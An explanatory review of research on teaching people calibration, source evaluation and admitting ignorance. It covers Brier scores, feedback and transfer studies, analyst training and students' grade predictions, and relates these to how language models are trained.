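# What classroom research on teaching calibration and source evaluation offers the training of language models

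## What does it mean to teach calibration, source evaluation and admitting ignorance?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. Like people, they state wrong answers with confidence, repeat unreliable sources and guess when they do not know. For decades, psychologists and education researchers have tried to teach students to match their confidence to their accuracy, check where a claim comes from, and say "I don't know" when they don't. Developers of language models are now trying to teach models the same things using different methods.

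Researchers already use some of the same measures for people and language models. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) compare the confidence judgements of the two and report that both tend to be overconfident when they do the same task. Whether the same kinds of teaching help both is a separate question, and answering it first requires a few definitions.

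### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A person is calibrated if 70% of the answers they give at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard account. Someone who often says 80% is overconfident if 70% of those answers are right, and underconfident if 95% are. A single wrong answer at 80% doesn't show whether a person is calibrated.

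To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers, group those with similar confidence (all those between 60% and 69%, say) and compare each group's average confidence with its percentage of correct answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against tests with only a few questions, because these may happen to include several that mislead most people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and anyone misled by them can't score as well calibrated.

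Discrimination, which psychologists also call sensitivity or resolution, is the separate ability to give higher confidence to one's right answers than to one's wrong ones. One common measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50% and perfect discrimination is 100%. Steyvers and Peters put GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, at about 78% on multiple-choice questions. The model was also overconfident on those questions, so it discriminated fairly well but was poorly calibrated.

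The Brier score reflects both abilities in one number. It takes the gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *c* (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it, and averages over all *N* answers:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *c*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in answers that are all wrong.

Suppose Ana answers ten questions, says "90%" every time and gets six right. Her penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.3, an average of 0.33 per question. Ben also gets six right, but he says "60%" every time. His penalty is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one, for a total of 2.4 and an average of 0.24.

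Ben is perfectly calibrated, but he cannot tell his right answers from his wrong ones, since he gives them all the same confidence, 60%. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes confidence without any discrimination as entirely uninformative. That is a little too strong for Ben, because a listener can infer from his 60% that about four in ten of his answers are wrong, though not which ones.

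*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the opposite case, in which a person, here called Cleo, reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one, and is right 60% of the time. Over ten answers her Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than Ben's, although her confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The paper also gives a formula that explains this result by splitting the Brier score into the variance of the outcomes, plus calibration error, minus resolution.

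| Student | Stated confidence | Outcome variance | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% always | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 60% always | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cleo | 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Cleo's problem is easy to fix. A listener who learns that she says 90% when she is right and 80% when she is wrong can tell exactly which of her answers are right. Reinterpreting Ben's numbers wouldn't help, because they don't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones. A lesson that improves calibration may therefore have taught students only to lower their numbers, so a good study also measures discrimination.

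*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score to grade weather forecasters without tempting them into "playing the system", that is, forecasting something other than what they believed. Brier's original version counts rain and no rain separately, so it runs from 0 to 2. If a person's real chance of being right is *p* and they state *f*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is fixed once they have answered, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so the honest number is the best one to give. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

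Some reasonable-looking grading methods reward students for misstating their confidence. Suppose a teacher grades by the gap between confidence and outcome, without squaring it, and a smaller gap earns a better grade. A student with a 60% chance of being right then expects an average gap of 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so this method would teach students to exaggerate their confidence.

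### Abstention and source evaluation

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A person answers when their confidence is above some threshold and declines otherwise. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake, including any marks that a teacher deducts for wrong answers.

Useful abstention also depends on discrimination. With a threshold of 85%, Cleo answers the six questions she has right and declines the other four. Ben can only answer everything, if the threshold is below 60%, or decline everything. A count of "I don't know" answers is therefore a poor measure of a lesson, since a student who declines every question makes no errors but gives no useful answers either.

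Source evaluation means judging how far to trust a claim by finding out who is behind it, what they are in a position to know, and what they stand to gain. A test of this skill is also misleading if it contains only false claims, because a student who has learned to reject everything gets full marks. The test has to include true claims from good sources, and the researcher has to count how many of those the student accepts.

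### Transfer, and why the taught test is not enough

Schools that teach these habits usually hope for transfer, the use of a learned skill on tasks different from those practised. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) distinguishes near transfer from far transfer. Near transfer is between very similar situations, as when a garage mechanic repairs a new model of car with a familiar engine design. Far transfer is between situations that look remote from each other, as when a chess player applies "take control of the center" to politics. A student who learns calibration on one set of geography questions might show near transfer on another set, and far transfer when judging their own medical knowledge.

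Perkins and Salomon acknowledge that "near" and "far" transfer are intuitive terms with no exact scale. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research, sorts studies along nine dimensions of transfer and calls a single estimate for "far transfer" misguided. It is more useful to ask whether the subject, question format or setting changed between practice and test, and how long the delay was.

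Learning often fails to transfer to new settings. Perkins and Salomon recount how the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested the old belief that Latin trains the mind, and found that students who had taken it did no better in other subjects. Perkins and Salomon describe two ways that transfer can occur. On the "low road", which varied practice supports, a situation that resembles the practice triggers a well-drilled habit. On the "high road", the learner works out a general principle and deliberately looks for places to apply it, and it helps to have the principle stated clearly.

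A better score on the taught test doesn't show whether any of this has happened. Suppose Ana's teacher persuades her to say 60% instead of 90%. Her Brier score on the ten questions above improves from 0.33 to 0.24, but she may have learned only a number that suits that test. On an easier test, where she gets nine out of ten right, saying 60% gives her a score of 0.18, which is worse than the 0.09 she would have got by still saying 90%.

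Education researchers know this general problem well. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, note that lessons often appear twice as effective on the researchers' own tests as on tests written by others. In their analysis of 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials, the gap was smaller, at 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores spread). A researcher may write test items around the same few concepts, or even the same wording, that the lessons used. Such an aligned test is still useful, because a broad independent test can miss something that students learned. But a gain on the aligned test alone doesn't show how much they could do elsewhere.

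Even an off-the-shelf test can become a poor measure of achievement when schools prepare for it. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third-grade scores in a large, poor urban school district in the United States that had switched to a new commercial test after 1986. Mathematics scores dropped at the switch and then recovered over the next few years. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools. The median school scored about four academic months lower than in 1986, when that test was the official one.

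Schools had probably prepared students for the particular test in use, which explains the gap better than students making less effort on a test that did not count. When the researchers gave other students a second version of the district's current test, also without consequences, the scores came within one academic month of the official results. This was a preliminary analysis of one district, but the two different tests were similar in format and covered the same subject, so even near transfer was weak.

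### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives an enormous amount of text, split into words and pieces of words. It repeatedly predicts the next piece by assigning a probability to every candidate. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives the piece that actually came next.

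Pretraining usually measures error with the logarithmic score, which, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. It therefore pushes a model towards calibration about which words come next, but not about whether a statement is true. If most texts repeat a mistake, a model that predicts those texts well will repeat it too.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be a human rater, a program that checks a result, or another model. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, but any fault in the scoring also shapes the model.

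A model's answers can also change after training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning at the moment of use. A developer or user can influence the answers without altering the weights by putting instructions and examples into the prompt, the text the model receives.

Researchers can get a model's confidence by asking for it in words ("I'm 70% sure") or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities are consistently better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Apart from indirect signs such as hesitation, a teacher can only ask students how confident they are.

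### Four things a teacher can change

A lesson in calibration or source evaluation can vary in what the teacher explains, which worked examples the class sees, what feedback students get and how the teacher grades them. Each of these has a rough counterpart in training a language model.

| What the teacher changes | In the classroom | Closest counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The teacher says what 70% confidence means, or why a website's owner matters | Instructions in the prompt, or training texts that state the rule |
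| Worked examples | The class studies good answers, some with modest confidence and some that say "I don't know" | Fine-tuning on sample answers of the same kind |
| Feedback | Students learn which answers were right and how their confidence compared | Checks of the model's own answers, with the results used in further training |
| Grading | The teacher awards points by a rule, such as the Brier score | The scoring rule in reinforcement learning |

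Feedback is information about how an answer turned out, while grading assigns the answer a value. A student can get feedback without a grade, as when a teacher goes through the answers to a quiz that does not count. In reinforcement learning, a model usually receives both as a single number.

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019), Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues gave 61 adults eight sessions of judging which of two images had brighter lines and rating their confidence each time. Everyone received points after every 27 judgements. One group's points depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, calculated as one minus the Brier score, while the other's depended on the difficulty level they had reached. This is about as close as classroom and laboratory designs get to the way developers train a model by reinforcement.

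The table's comparison still needs testing, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. Steyvers and Peters list improvement through training as a similarity between people and models, but they also note that people are thought to form a separate, second judgement about their own decisions, which models may not do unless a prompt asks for it. The explanation row looks weak because an instruction in a prompt is gone when the conversation ends, while a student may remember a rule for years or forget it within days.

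A fair test of the comparison between students and language models would change the same thing for both and check whether the results follow the same pattern, on new tasks as well as practised ones. For example, if a proper scoring rule corrected students' overconfidence only in the subject they practised, the effect in models should be equally narrow if the comparison holds. A model that improved across many unrelated subjects would then be evidence against the comparison.

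## Does practice with feedback make people calibrated, and does it carry over to new subjects?

Practice with feedback usually reduces people's overconfidence on the kind of question they practised, and it works quickly. The improvement carries over to some new tasks but not others. In several of the studies below, people seem to have learned mainly to state lower confidence, which helps only where they were overconfident.

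### Most of the learning follows the first feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 training sessions of 200 judgements each. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe the procedure. For each judgement, participants chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and stated how likely their choice was to be right. After each session they received a graph of their confidence against their accuracy, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and discussed the results for 5 to 10 minutes.

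Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback. The remaining 2,000 judgements added little. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw the same pattern in a second experiment, which cut the training to three sessions.

They also tested their trainees on other tasks that called for probabilities. The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, so they had little to gain there. A general instruction to be less confident could have made their probabilities on those tasks less accurate.

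People learned quickly, which suggests that they learned to adjust their stated confidence. One round of feedback is enough to show them that "90%" should have been "75%", but it is probably too little to teach them to notice which particular answers are wrong. The feedback did not improve discrimination in this study.

The psychologists P. A. Adams and J. K. Adams reported in 1958 that feedback improved people's confidence judgements. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the study had no control group doing an equally engaging task. The participants who got feedback also felt much more enthusiastic about the experiment, so some of their improvement may have come from trying harder.

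### A warning carries over more easily than a skill

People who are more overconfident about one subject tend to be slightly more overconfident about others. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, compared students' confidence in their general knowledge with their confidence in their memory of an event they had witnessed. Overconfidence on the two tests correlated at 0.34 in one experiment and 0.17 in another.

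In the second experiment, the researchers tried to use feedback on one subject to correct overconfidence on another. Ninety-six students watched a film clip of about three minutes and answered 50 general-knowledge questions. Two days later they answered 50 questions about the film. On the first page of the film test, one group read that they had been overconfident on the general-knowledge questions. Another group read only that most people are overconfident, and a third group got no feedback.

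The students who read either message were 56% confident on average, compared with 69% for those who read neither. They were overconfident by 6 percentage points, compared with 17 for the others. But neither their discrimination nor their calibration score improved.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the percentage of right answers, so it can fall without any improvement in calibration. For example, a student might be 60% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time and, equally often, 80% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. The errors cancel, so the student's overconfidence is zero, even though the student is badly calibrated at both levels.

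The general message worked almost as well as the personal one. Students who read that they themselves had been overconfident ended up 2 points overconfident, compared with 10 points for those who read about people in general, but the difference was only marginally significant. This looks more like following advice than using a skill built through practice.

*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* reports a harder test, in which people trained on general questions and then answered questions about petroleum engineering. The training worked on the general questions but carried over only to a limited extent to the engineering ones. The paper attributes this to recognition failure, meaning that the participants did not realise that what they had learned from the general questions also applied to their own field.

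That explanation fits what Perkins and Salomon call the high road to transfer, in which a learner has to see that a general principle applies to a new case. If it is right, a reminder may be enough. Bornstein and Zickafoose put their message at the top of the new test, where its relevance was obvious, and confidence fell. But they had no group that read the message only at the earlier test, so their study can't show how much the timing mattered. Language models fine-tuned to state their confidence show similar limits on unfamiliar tasks, although they may fail there for other reasons.

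### Teaching the subject can raise overconfidence

Stone and Opel tested whether students who learn more about a subject also become better judges of what they know. Their participants were 84 undergraduates who knew little about art history. The students saw 100 slides of artworks, half hard and half easy, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages.

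The researchers then split them into three groups for 45 minutes. In one group, each student spent a few minutes reviewing a graph of their own calibration with an experimenter and got advice to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on the typical features of each period and practised on 20 slides. The control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

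| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | Correct, hard slides | Discrimination index, hard slides | Brier score, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on confidence | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 56% → 58% | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 57% → 71% | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 58% → 60% | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

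A higher discrimination index is better, and a negative overconfidence figure means underconfidence.

Feedback on confidence reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The art lecture improved discrimination but made the students more overconfident on the easy slides. On the hard slides, they got 14 percentage points more of the answers right, which would normally have reduced their overconfidence. It hardly changed, because their confidence rose about as much as their accuracy.

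Stone and Opel think this mistake was reasonable. The lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules, and the students could not find out how well those rules worked. An earlier study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had the opposite result. People who studied samples of European and American handwriting then identified the handwriting correctly 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people who had not, and they were less overconfident. They had to work out their own rules from the samples, so they may have expected less of themselves.

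The students who received feedback improved in a rather crude way. They almost stopped using 0% and 100%, and most of their answers fell between 30% and 70%. This suited the hard slides but left them slightly underconfident on the easy ones, where the drop was not reliably larger than in the control group.

The last column of the table shows why the Brier score alone is a poor guide to what a lesson has taught. On the hard slides, only the group that heard the half-hour art history lecture improved its score significantly more than the control group did. Judged by that score alone, the lecture would seem to be better calibration training than feedback on calibration.

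Other experiments mostly support the view that calibration and discrimination need separate lessons. Stone and Opel cite a 1992 study by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast the results of football games. Feedback about calibration improved calibration but not discrimination, and feedback about discrimination improved neither. In a 1988 study by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod, feedback improved discrimination, but participants had left more than a third of the questions unanswered. Stone and Opel suspect that the trained group used a wider range of numbers, which raises the discrimination score without any real gain.

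Their own experiment took about two hours and used the same type of slide throughout. It therefore separates the effects of the two lessons well, but it can't show whether either effect would last or carry over to another subject.

### Can long practice improve discrimination?

Weeks of practice might improve discrimination even if a few minutes of feedback can't. Carpenter and colleagues tested this with their eight sessions of brightness judgements, in which only one of the two groups earned points for calibration. The computer kept adjusting the images' brightness to hold everyone at about 75% correct, so any change in calibration could not come from the task becoming easier.

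The group that earned points for calibration became better calibrated, and the other group became slightly worse. The improvement carried over to images they had not practised on, and to a memory task that asked which of two images they had seen before. Carpenter and colleagues also reported better discrimination, after allowing for people's ability at the task. Their evidence was inconclusive on whether the gain in discrimination carried over to the memory task. Unlike the art students who got feedback on their confidence, these participants became more confident.

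Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, noticed that the change was too sudden to look like gradual learning over eight sessions. In the original data, average confidence jumped between the last five judgements before training and the first five of the first training session. From that session onward, the trained group's discrimination improved no more than the control group's.

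Two other things had changed at the same time. Participants had received no points in the session before training, and rewards can raise people's confidence whether or not they perform better. The confidence scale had also changed meaning for the trained group. Everyone rated their confidence from 1 ("very low") to 4 ("very high"). A pure guess between two images is right half the time, so "very low" would naturally mean 50%. But the scoring rule treated ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so a rating of 1 meant certainty of having picked the wrong image.

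The points depended on one minus the Brier score, so someone who was guessing could expect a score of 0.5 for choosing 1. Choosing 3 would earn 0.89 if the guess was right and 0.56 if it was wrong, or 0.72 on average. Participants who understood the rule would give higher ratings straight away, with no new insight into their own judgements.

Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with 18 new people. They gave points in every session, including the first and last, and made a rating of 1 mean 50% throughout. Discrimination did not improve compared with the original control group, and the data favoured no improvement over improvement by about six to one. The sample was small because the researchers had decided in advance to stop once the evidence was clear enough. The new participants discriminated somewhat better at the start, perhaps because they were already earning points, so they may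 have had less room to improve.

The claim that this training improves discrimination has not held up well. The gain in calibration is harder to dismiss, because the replication did not retest the calibration score or its transfer to the memory task. But simulations by Carpenter and colleagues show that raising all of one's confidence ratings would be enough to improve that score. The participants may have learned a better way to use a four-point scale in the first training session and kept using it in the memory task, which would still be transfer, but of a convention for reporting confidence.

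A much larger study also found that feedback did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, asked 443 people whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os, and how confident they were. About half saw "correct" or "wrong" after every judgement. In a further experiment with 75 people, feedback still had not improved discrimination after seven days and 3,500 judgements.

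Feedback brought people's average confidence closer into line with their ability. Among those who received it, more accurate participants tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with almost zero among those who didn't. The benefit disappeared when the same people went on, in the same sitting, to judge without feedback whether a grid contained more red or more blue circles.

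Switching from letters to colours is a very small change for a test of transfer. However, Haddara and Rahnev told people only whether they were right, and left them to work out what that implied about their confidence. Carpenter and colleagues gave participants an explicit scoring rule and explained it, which may have taught them something that carries over more easily to new tasks.

### Training for analysts and forecasters

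Intelligence analysts give probabilities as part of their job but rarely get prompt feedback on their accuracy, so they seem good candidates for training. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course.

The course includes repeated quizzes with feedback and teaches two techniques. In the "equivalent bet", the trainee imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. A trainee who says 80% but prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number, while one who prefers to bet on the answer should raise it. In the "premortem", the trainee assumes their answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts the answer.

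The course quizzes covered general knowledge, whereas the researchers' tests were about city populations. Analysts judged 20 statements true or false and gave their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. They also gave 20 ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing a city's true population. Most took the second test within a few days of finishing the course.

Before the course, the analysts' ranges were much too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence. This bias shrank by 1.17 standard deviations after the course, a very large effect. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course increased their underconfidence by 0.37 standard deviations. The analysts who improved most on one test were no more likely than others to improve on the other, even though both tests were about city populations.

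Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly lowered confidence. It would have looked highly effective if tested only with ranges, but harmful if tested only with true-or-false statements. The course's content explains much of the drop in confidence. It teaches trainees to start with extremely wide ranges, covers overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and has trainees think of reasons they might be wrong but not reasons they might be right.

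There was no control group, so part of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice, though practice alone would not obviously make people worse on one of the tests. A course that lowers confidence could also make analysts' real forecasts less informative, since Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts in which analysts were underconfident.

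The best results for professional-style training come from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% relative to untrained forecasters over four years of tournaments. A 10% improvement would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is modest. But the forecasts covered many subjects and continued for months after the lesson, so they are much better evidence of a usable skill than a quiz the next day.

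It is less clear how much of the gain came from better calibration. The training also taught ways of reasoning about a forecast, such as checking how often similar events have happened before, which can improve discrimination as well. Better calibration probably contributed, since forecasters trained with performance feedback in a 2017 study by Moore and colleagues, cited by Kelly and Mandel, were better calibrated, mainly because they were less overconfident.

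### Does better calibration change what people do?

Nearly all of these studies measure only the confidence people state. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) asked whether feedback on confidence also changes people's later decisions about whether to rely on memory or set a reminder.

Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for a few that had to go to a particular side. They could remember which ones these were and earn 10 points for each, or mark them with a reminder and earn fewer points. Someone who remembers 60% of these circles unaided, and gets all of them right with reminders, should choose reminders whenever a circle with a reminder earns more than 6 points. The researchers could so work out each person's best strategy and compare it with what they did.

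Before the main task, half of the 164 participants in the first experiment predicted their accuracy on each of five practice rounds and then saw how well they had done. The rest practised without predictions or feedback. Most participants underestimated their memory. Those who had received feedback mispredicted their accuracy on the main task by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 26 for the others.

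Feedback also improved people's choices about when to use reminders. Without it, they accepted reminders at a value 1.6 points below the level at which they should have switched, compared with 0.8 points below with feedback, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations.

An earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert used nine practice rounds and found better calibration but no change in the use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert used a more sensitive measure and paid a £1 bonus to everyone who scored in the top half. People may act on a better estimate of their own memory only when something depends on it.

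A second experiment with 416 people tested which parts of the lesson reduced the bias. Making predictions and then seeing the actual result reduced it in both the predictions for the main task and the use of reminders. Making predictions alone reduced neither, and also telling people that they had been overconfident or underconfident brought no further improvement.

These benefits appeared only when the researchers measured the size of people's errors and ignored their direction. They had not registered that measure in advance, which weakens the result. On the measure they had planned, whether people leaned towards too many reminders or too few, the group with the fullest feedback did slightly worse than the control group.

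The size of the errors is still worth examining, because feedback can help some people by making them trust their memory more and others by making them trust it less, without changing the average. Calibration training should do both, but the analysts' course steadily pushed people towards lower confidence. The improvement in reminder use was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. People also practised and made their choices on the same task in the same sitting, so it is unclear whether they would set more sensible reminders on their own phones.

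## Do students learn to predict their own exam results?

In a real course, a student might predict only three or four exam scores in a semester, compared with hundreds of judgements in a laboratory study. Most students overestimate their scores, and seeing their results corrects this only slightly. Predictions improved more when teachers showed students how far off they had been or taught them about overconfidence, but the gains were usually small.

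### Why low scorers look overconfident

Just before the exam, students usually write down the score they expect, and researchers subtract the actual score from the prediction. A student who predicts 85% and gets 70% has overpredicted by 15 percentage points. Researchers often call this gap calibration, but it is a crude measure. Because students give only one number for the whole exam, researchers can't use it to measure discrimination, which is whether students are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

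The students who do worst on an exam tend to overpredict their scores the most, while the best often underpredict theirs a little. Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in 1999 that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice that they lack it. But some of the pattern would appear even if weak students judged themselves as well as anyone else.

Suppose every student in a class has a 75% chance of getting each of 30 questions right, and everyone predicts a score of 75%. Luck alone will spread their scores, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The lowest-scoring quarter will average about 65% and the highest about 85%. The lowest quarter will look overconfident by 10 points and the highest underconfident by 10, although all the students knew the same amount. On the next exam both groups would average about 75%, a shift statisticians call regression to the mean.

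If the whole class also overpredicts by 8 points, the lowest quarter will predict scores 18 points too high and the highest only 2 points too low, much like the results from real courses. Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that regression and a general tendency to think oneself better than average predict people's errors about their own performance.

The limits of the scale have a similar effect. A student who scores 95% can overpredict by at most 5 points, while one who scores 40% can overpredict by up to 60. Careless guesses therefore tend to be too high for low scorers and too low for high scorers. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by grouping students by their average over several exams, but the scale's limits remain.

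### Repeated exams bring only a small correction

Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, followed 110 students in an online introductory psychology course and 66 who took it in person. Students predicted a letter grade immediately before each of four exams, and the researchers converted it to a percentage. They grouped students by their average score on all four exams. These are the results for the in-person classes:

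| Students, by average score | Exam 1: predicted | Exam 1: actual | Exam 4: predicted | Exam 4: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 86.5% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 66.0% |
| Second quarter | 87.8% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Third quarter | 86.7% | 76.1% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Highest quarter | 88.0% | 83.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% |

The lowest quarter overpredicted by about 19 points on average over the semester. Each exam had 30 questions, so by the same arithmetic as in the example above, luck with individual questions could account for at most about 5 of those points.

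It is less clear that weak students are especially bad at judging themselves. Before the first exam, all four groups predicted almost the same score, equivalent to a B-plus. The weakest students made the largest errors because a B-plus was furthest from their actual scores. An optimistic guess shared by nearly the whole class would explain this pattern at least as well as poor self-judgment particular to weak students.

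By the fourth exam, the lowest-scoring quarter of students had lowered their predictions by 7 points, but those predictions were still 13 points too high. With only 16 students in that group, the change is uncertain. In the online course, the gap between the lowest quarter's predicted and actual scores went from 15 points on the first exam to 8 on the third and 11 on the last. Foster and colleagues reported in 2017 that students were still overconfident after thirteen class exams.

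These students got less feedback than the people in laboratory training. They could look up their grades, and most did, but nobody told them that their predictions had been wrong. Karaca and colleagues also cite earlier work in which students lowered their predictions right after feedback, then returned to unrealistic ones. A student may also have good reason to expect a better grade next time, such as a plan to study more.

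### Do weak students know that they are guessing too high?

A student who predicts a B-plus may believe it or only hope for it. To find out which, Karaca and colleagues also asked students to rate their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. The lowest quarter's ratings stayed close to 3, "moderately confident", all semester. The researchers concluded that these students continued to believe their predictions, although at that level of confidence they were not certain of them.

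Pilotti, El Alaoui and Waked (2024), in *Grade prediction in the middle east*, found more signs of doubt among 799 students taking a final exam at a Saudi university. Before the exam, students who went on to score 65% or less overpredicted their scores by 29.5 points on average, even though the instructions asked for realistic rather than hopeful predictions. Their average confidence was 2.05 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.49 among students who scored 80% or more. After the exam, the low scorers still overestimated their scores by 17.7 points, but their confidence had dropped to 1.59.

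Pilotti and colleagues see these predictions as wishful thinking by students who partly expect a bad result. They grouped students by their score on the same exam, so bad luck probably exaggerates the 29.5 points. Bad luck doesn't so easily explain why students who did badly were less confident before they saw any questions.

However, students do not always doubt their predictions after a poor result. In *Metacognitive awareness and confidence as predictors of academic performance in pharmacy students*, Alfaraj, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) studied 151 pharmacy students in a course and found that their confidence in their grade predictions stayed high after they did worse than expected on the first exam.

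### A practice test helped on average, but not the weakest

Osterhage (2021), in *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, studied 341 students in an introductory biology course who could take an online practice test before each exam. The practice tests used questions from earlier years and immediately showed students their scores and the correct answers. About four in five students took the first one seriously enough to score above 20%, the level expected from guessing.

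Students who took the practice test overpredicted their first exam scores by 6.6 points, compared with 10.0 for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant on the three later exams. Students chose whether to take the practice test, so those who did may already have known more biology or been better at judging their own work.

The scores also suggest that the practice test did not lower students' predictions. Those who took it averaged 78.0% on the first exam, against 71.4% for the others. Adding the gaps to these scores gives average predictions of about 85% and 81%. The students who practised therefore predicted higher scores, but their actual scores were higher by an even larger margin. Either the practice taught them some biology or stronger students were more likely to choose it.

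Among the lowest-scoring quarter of students, those who took the practice test were no better calibrated than those who didn't, and if anything slightly worse. Many predicted much higher exam scores than they had just earned on the practice test. Osterhage suggests that some may have memorised the practice answers and mistaken this for knowing the subject. In the highest-scoring quarter, students who took the practice test underpredicted their exam scores more than those who didn't. These comparisons are shaky because Osterhage grouped students by the same exam score that she used to measure the gap between predicted and actual results.

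### Extra credit for accurate predictions

If students overpredict because they are hopeful, a reward for accuracy might persuade them to give a more honest prediction. *Calibration Research* (Bol and Hacker, 2012) describes a 2008 study by Hacker, Bol and Bahbahani that tested both rewards and reflection in a college course. The study offered some students one to four extra points on each of three exams, with more points for more accurate predictions. Among both the students who were offered the reward and those who were not, some reflected on their accuracy and others did not.

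The reward made predictions more accurate, but only among lower-achieving students. Bol and Hacker suggest that these students were more motivated to earn the extra points. Lower achievers also usually have larger prediction errors, so they have more room to improve than a strong student whose prediction is already within a few points of the actual score. Bol and Hacker report no comparable benefit from reflection. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups might have differed from the start.

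Other attempts to reward accuracy have had mixed results. Miller and Geraci, in *Training Metacognition in the Classroom* (2011), found that extra credit with very little feedback did not improve students' predictions. Tomes, in *Online Quizzes, Metacognition, and the Testing Effect*, reports that this extra credit was two percentage points on each of four exams, similar to the amount that had worked for lower achievers in the 2008 study.

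Ruthig and Kroke (2024), in *Improving accuracy in predictions about future performance*, randomly assigned students to different incentives. In their first study, some students were told they would gain two points if their prediction was within 5% of their score, and others that they would lose two points if it was not. Neither group was reliably more accurate than students with no incentive.

In the second study, students offered two points overpredicted their next exam score by 0.3 points on average, compared with 4.8 for those offered nothing. Students offered five points overpredicted by 1.7, which was not reliably better than no reward. Ruthig and Kroke think that five points may have sounded too good to be true.

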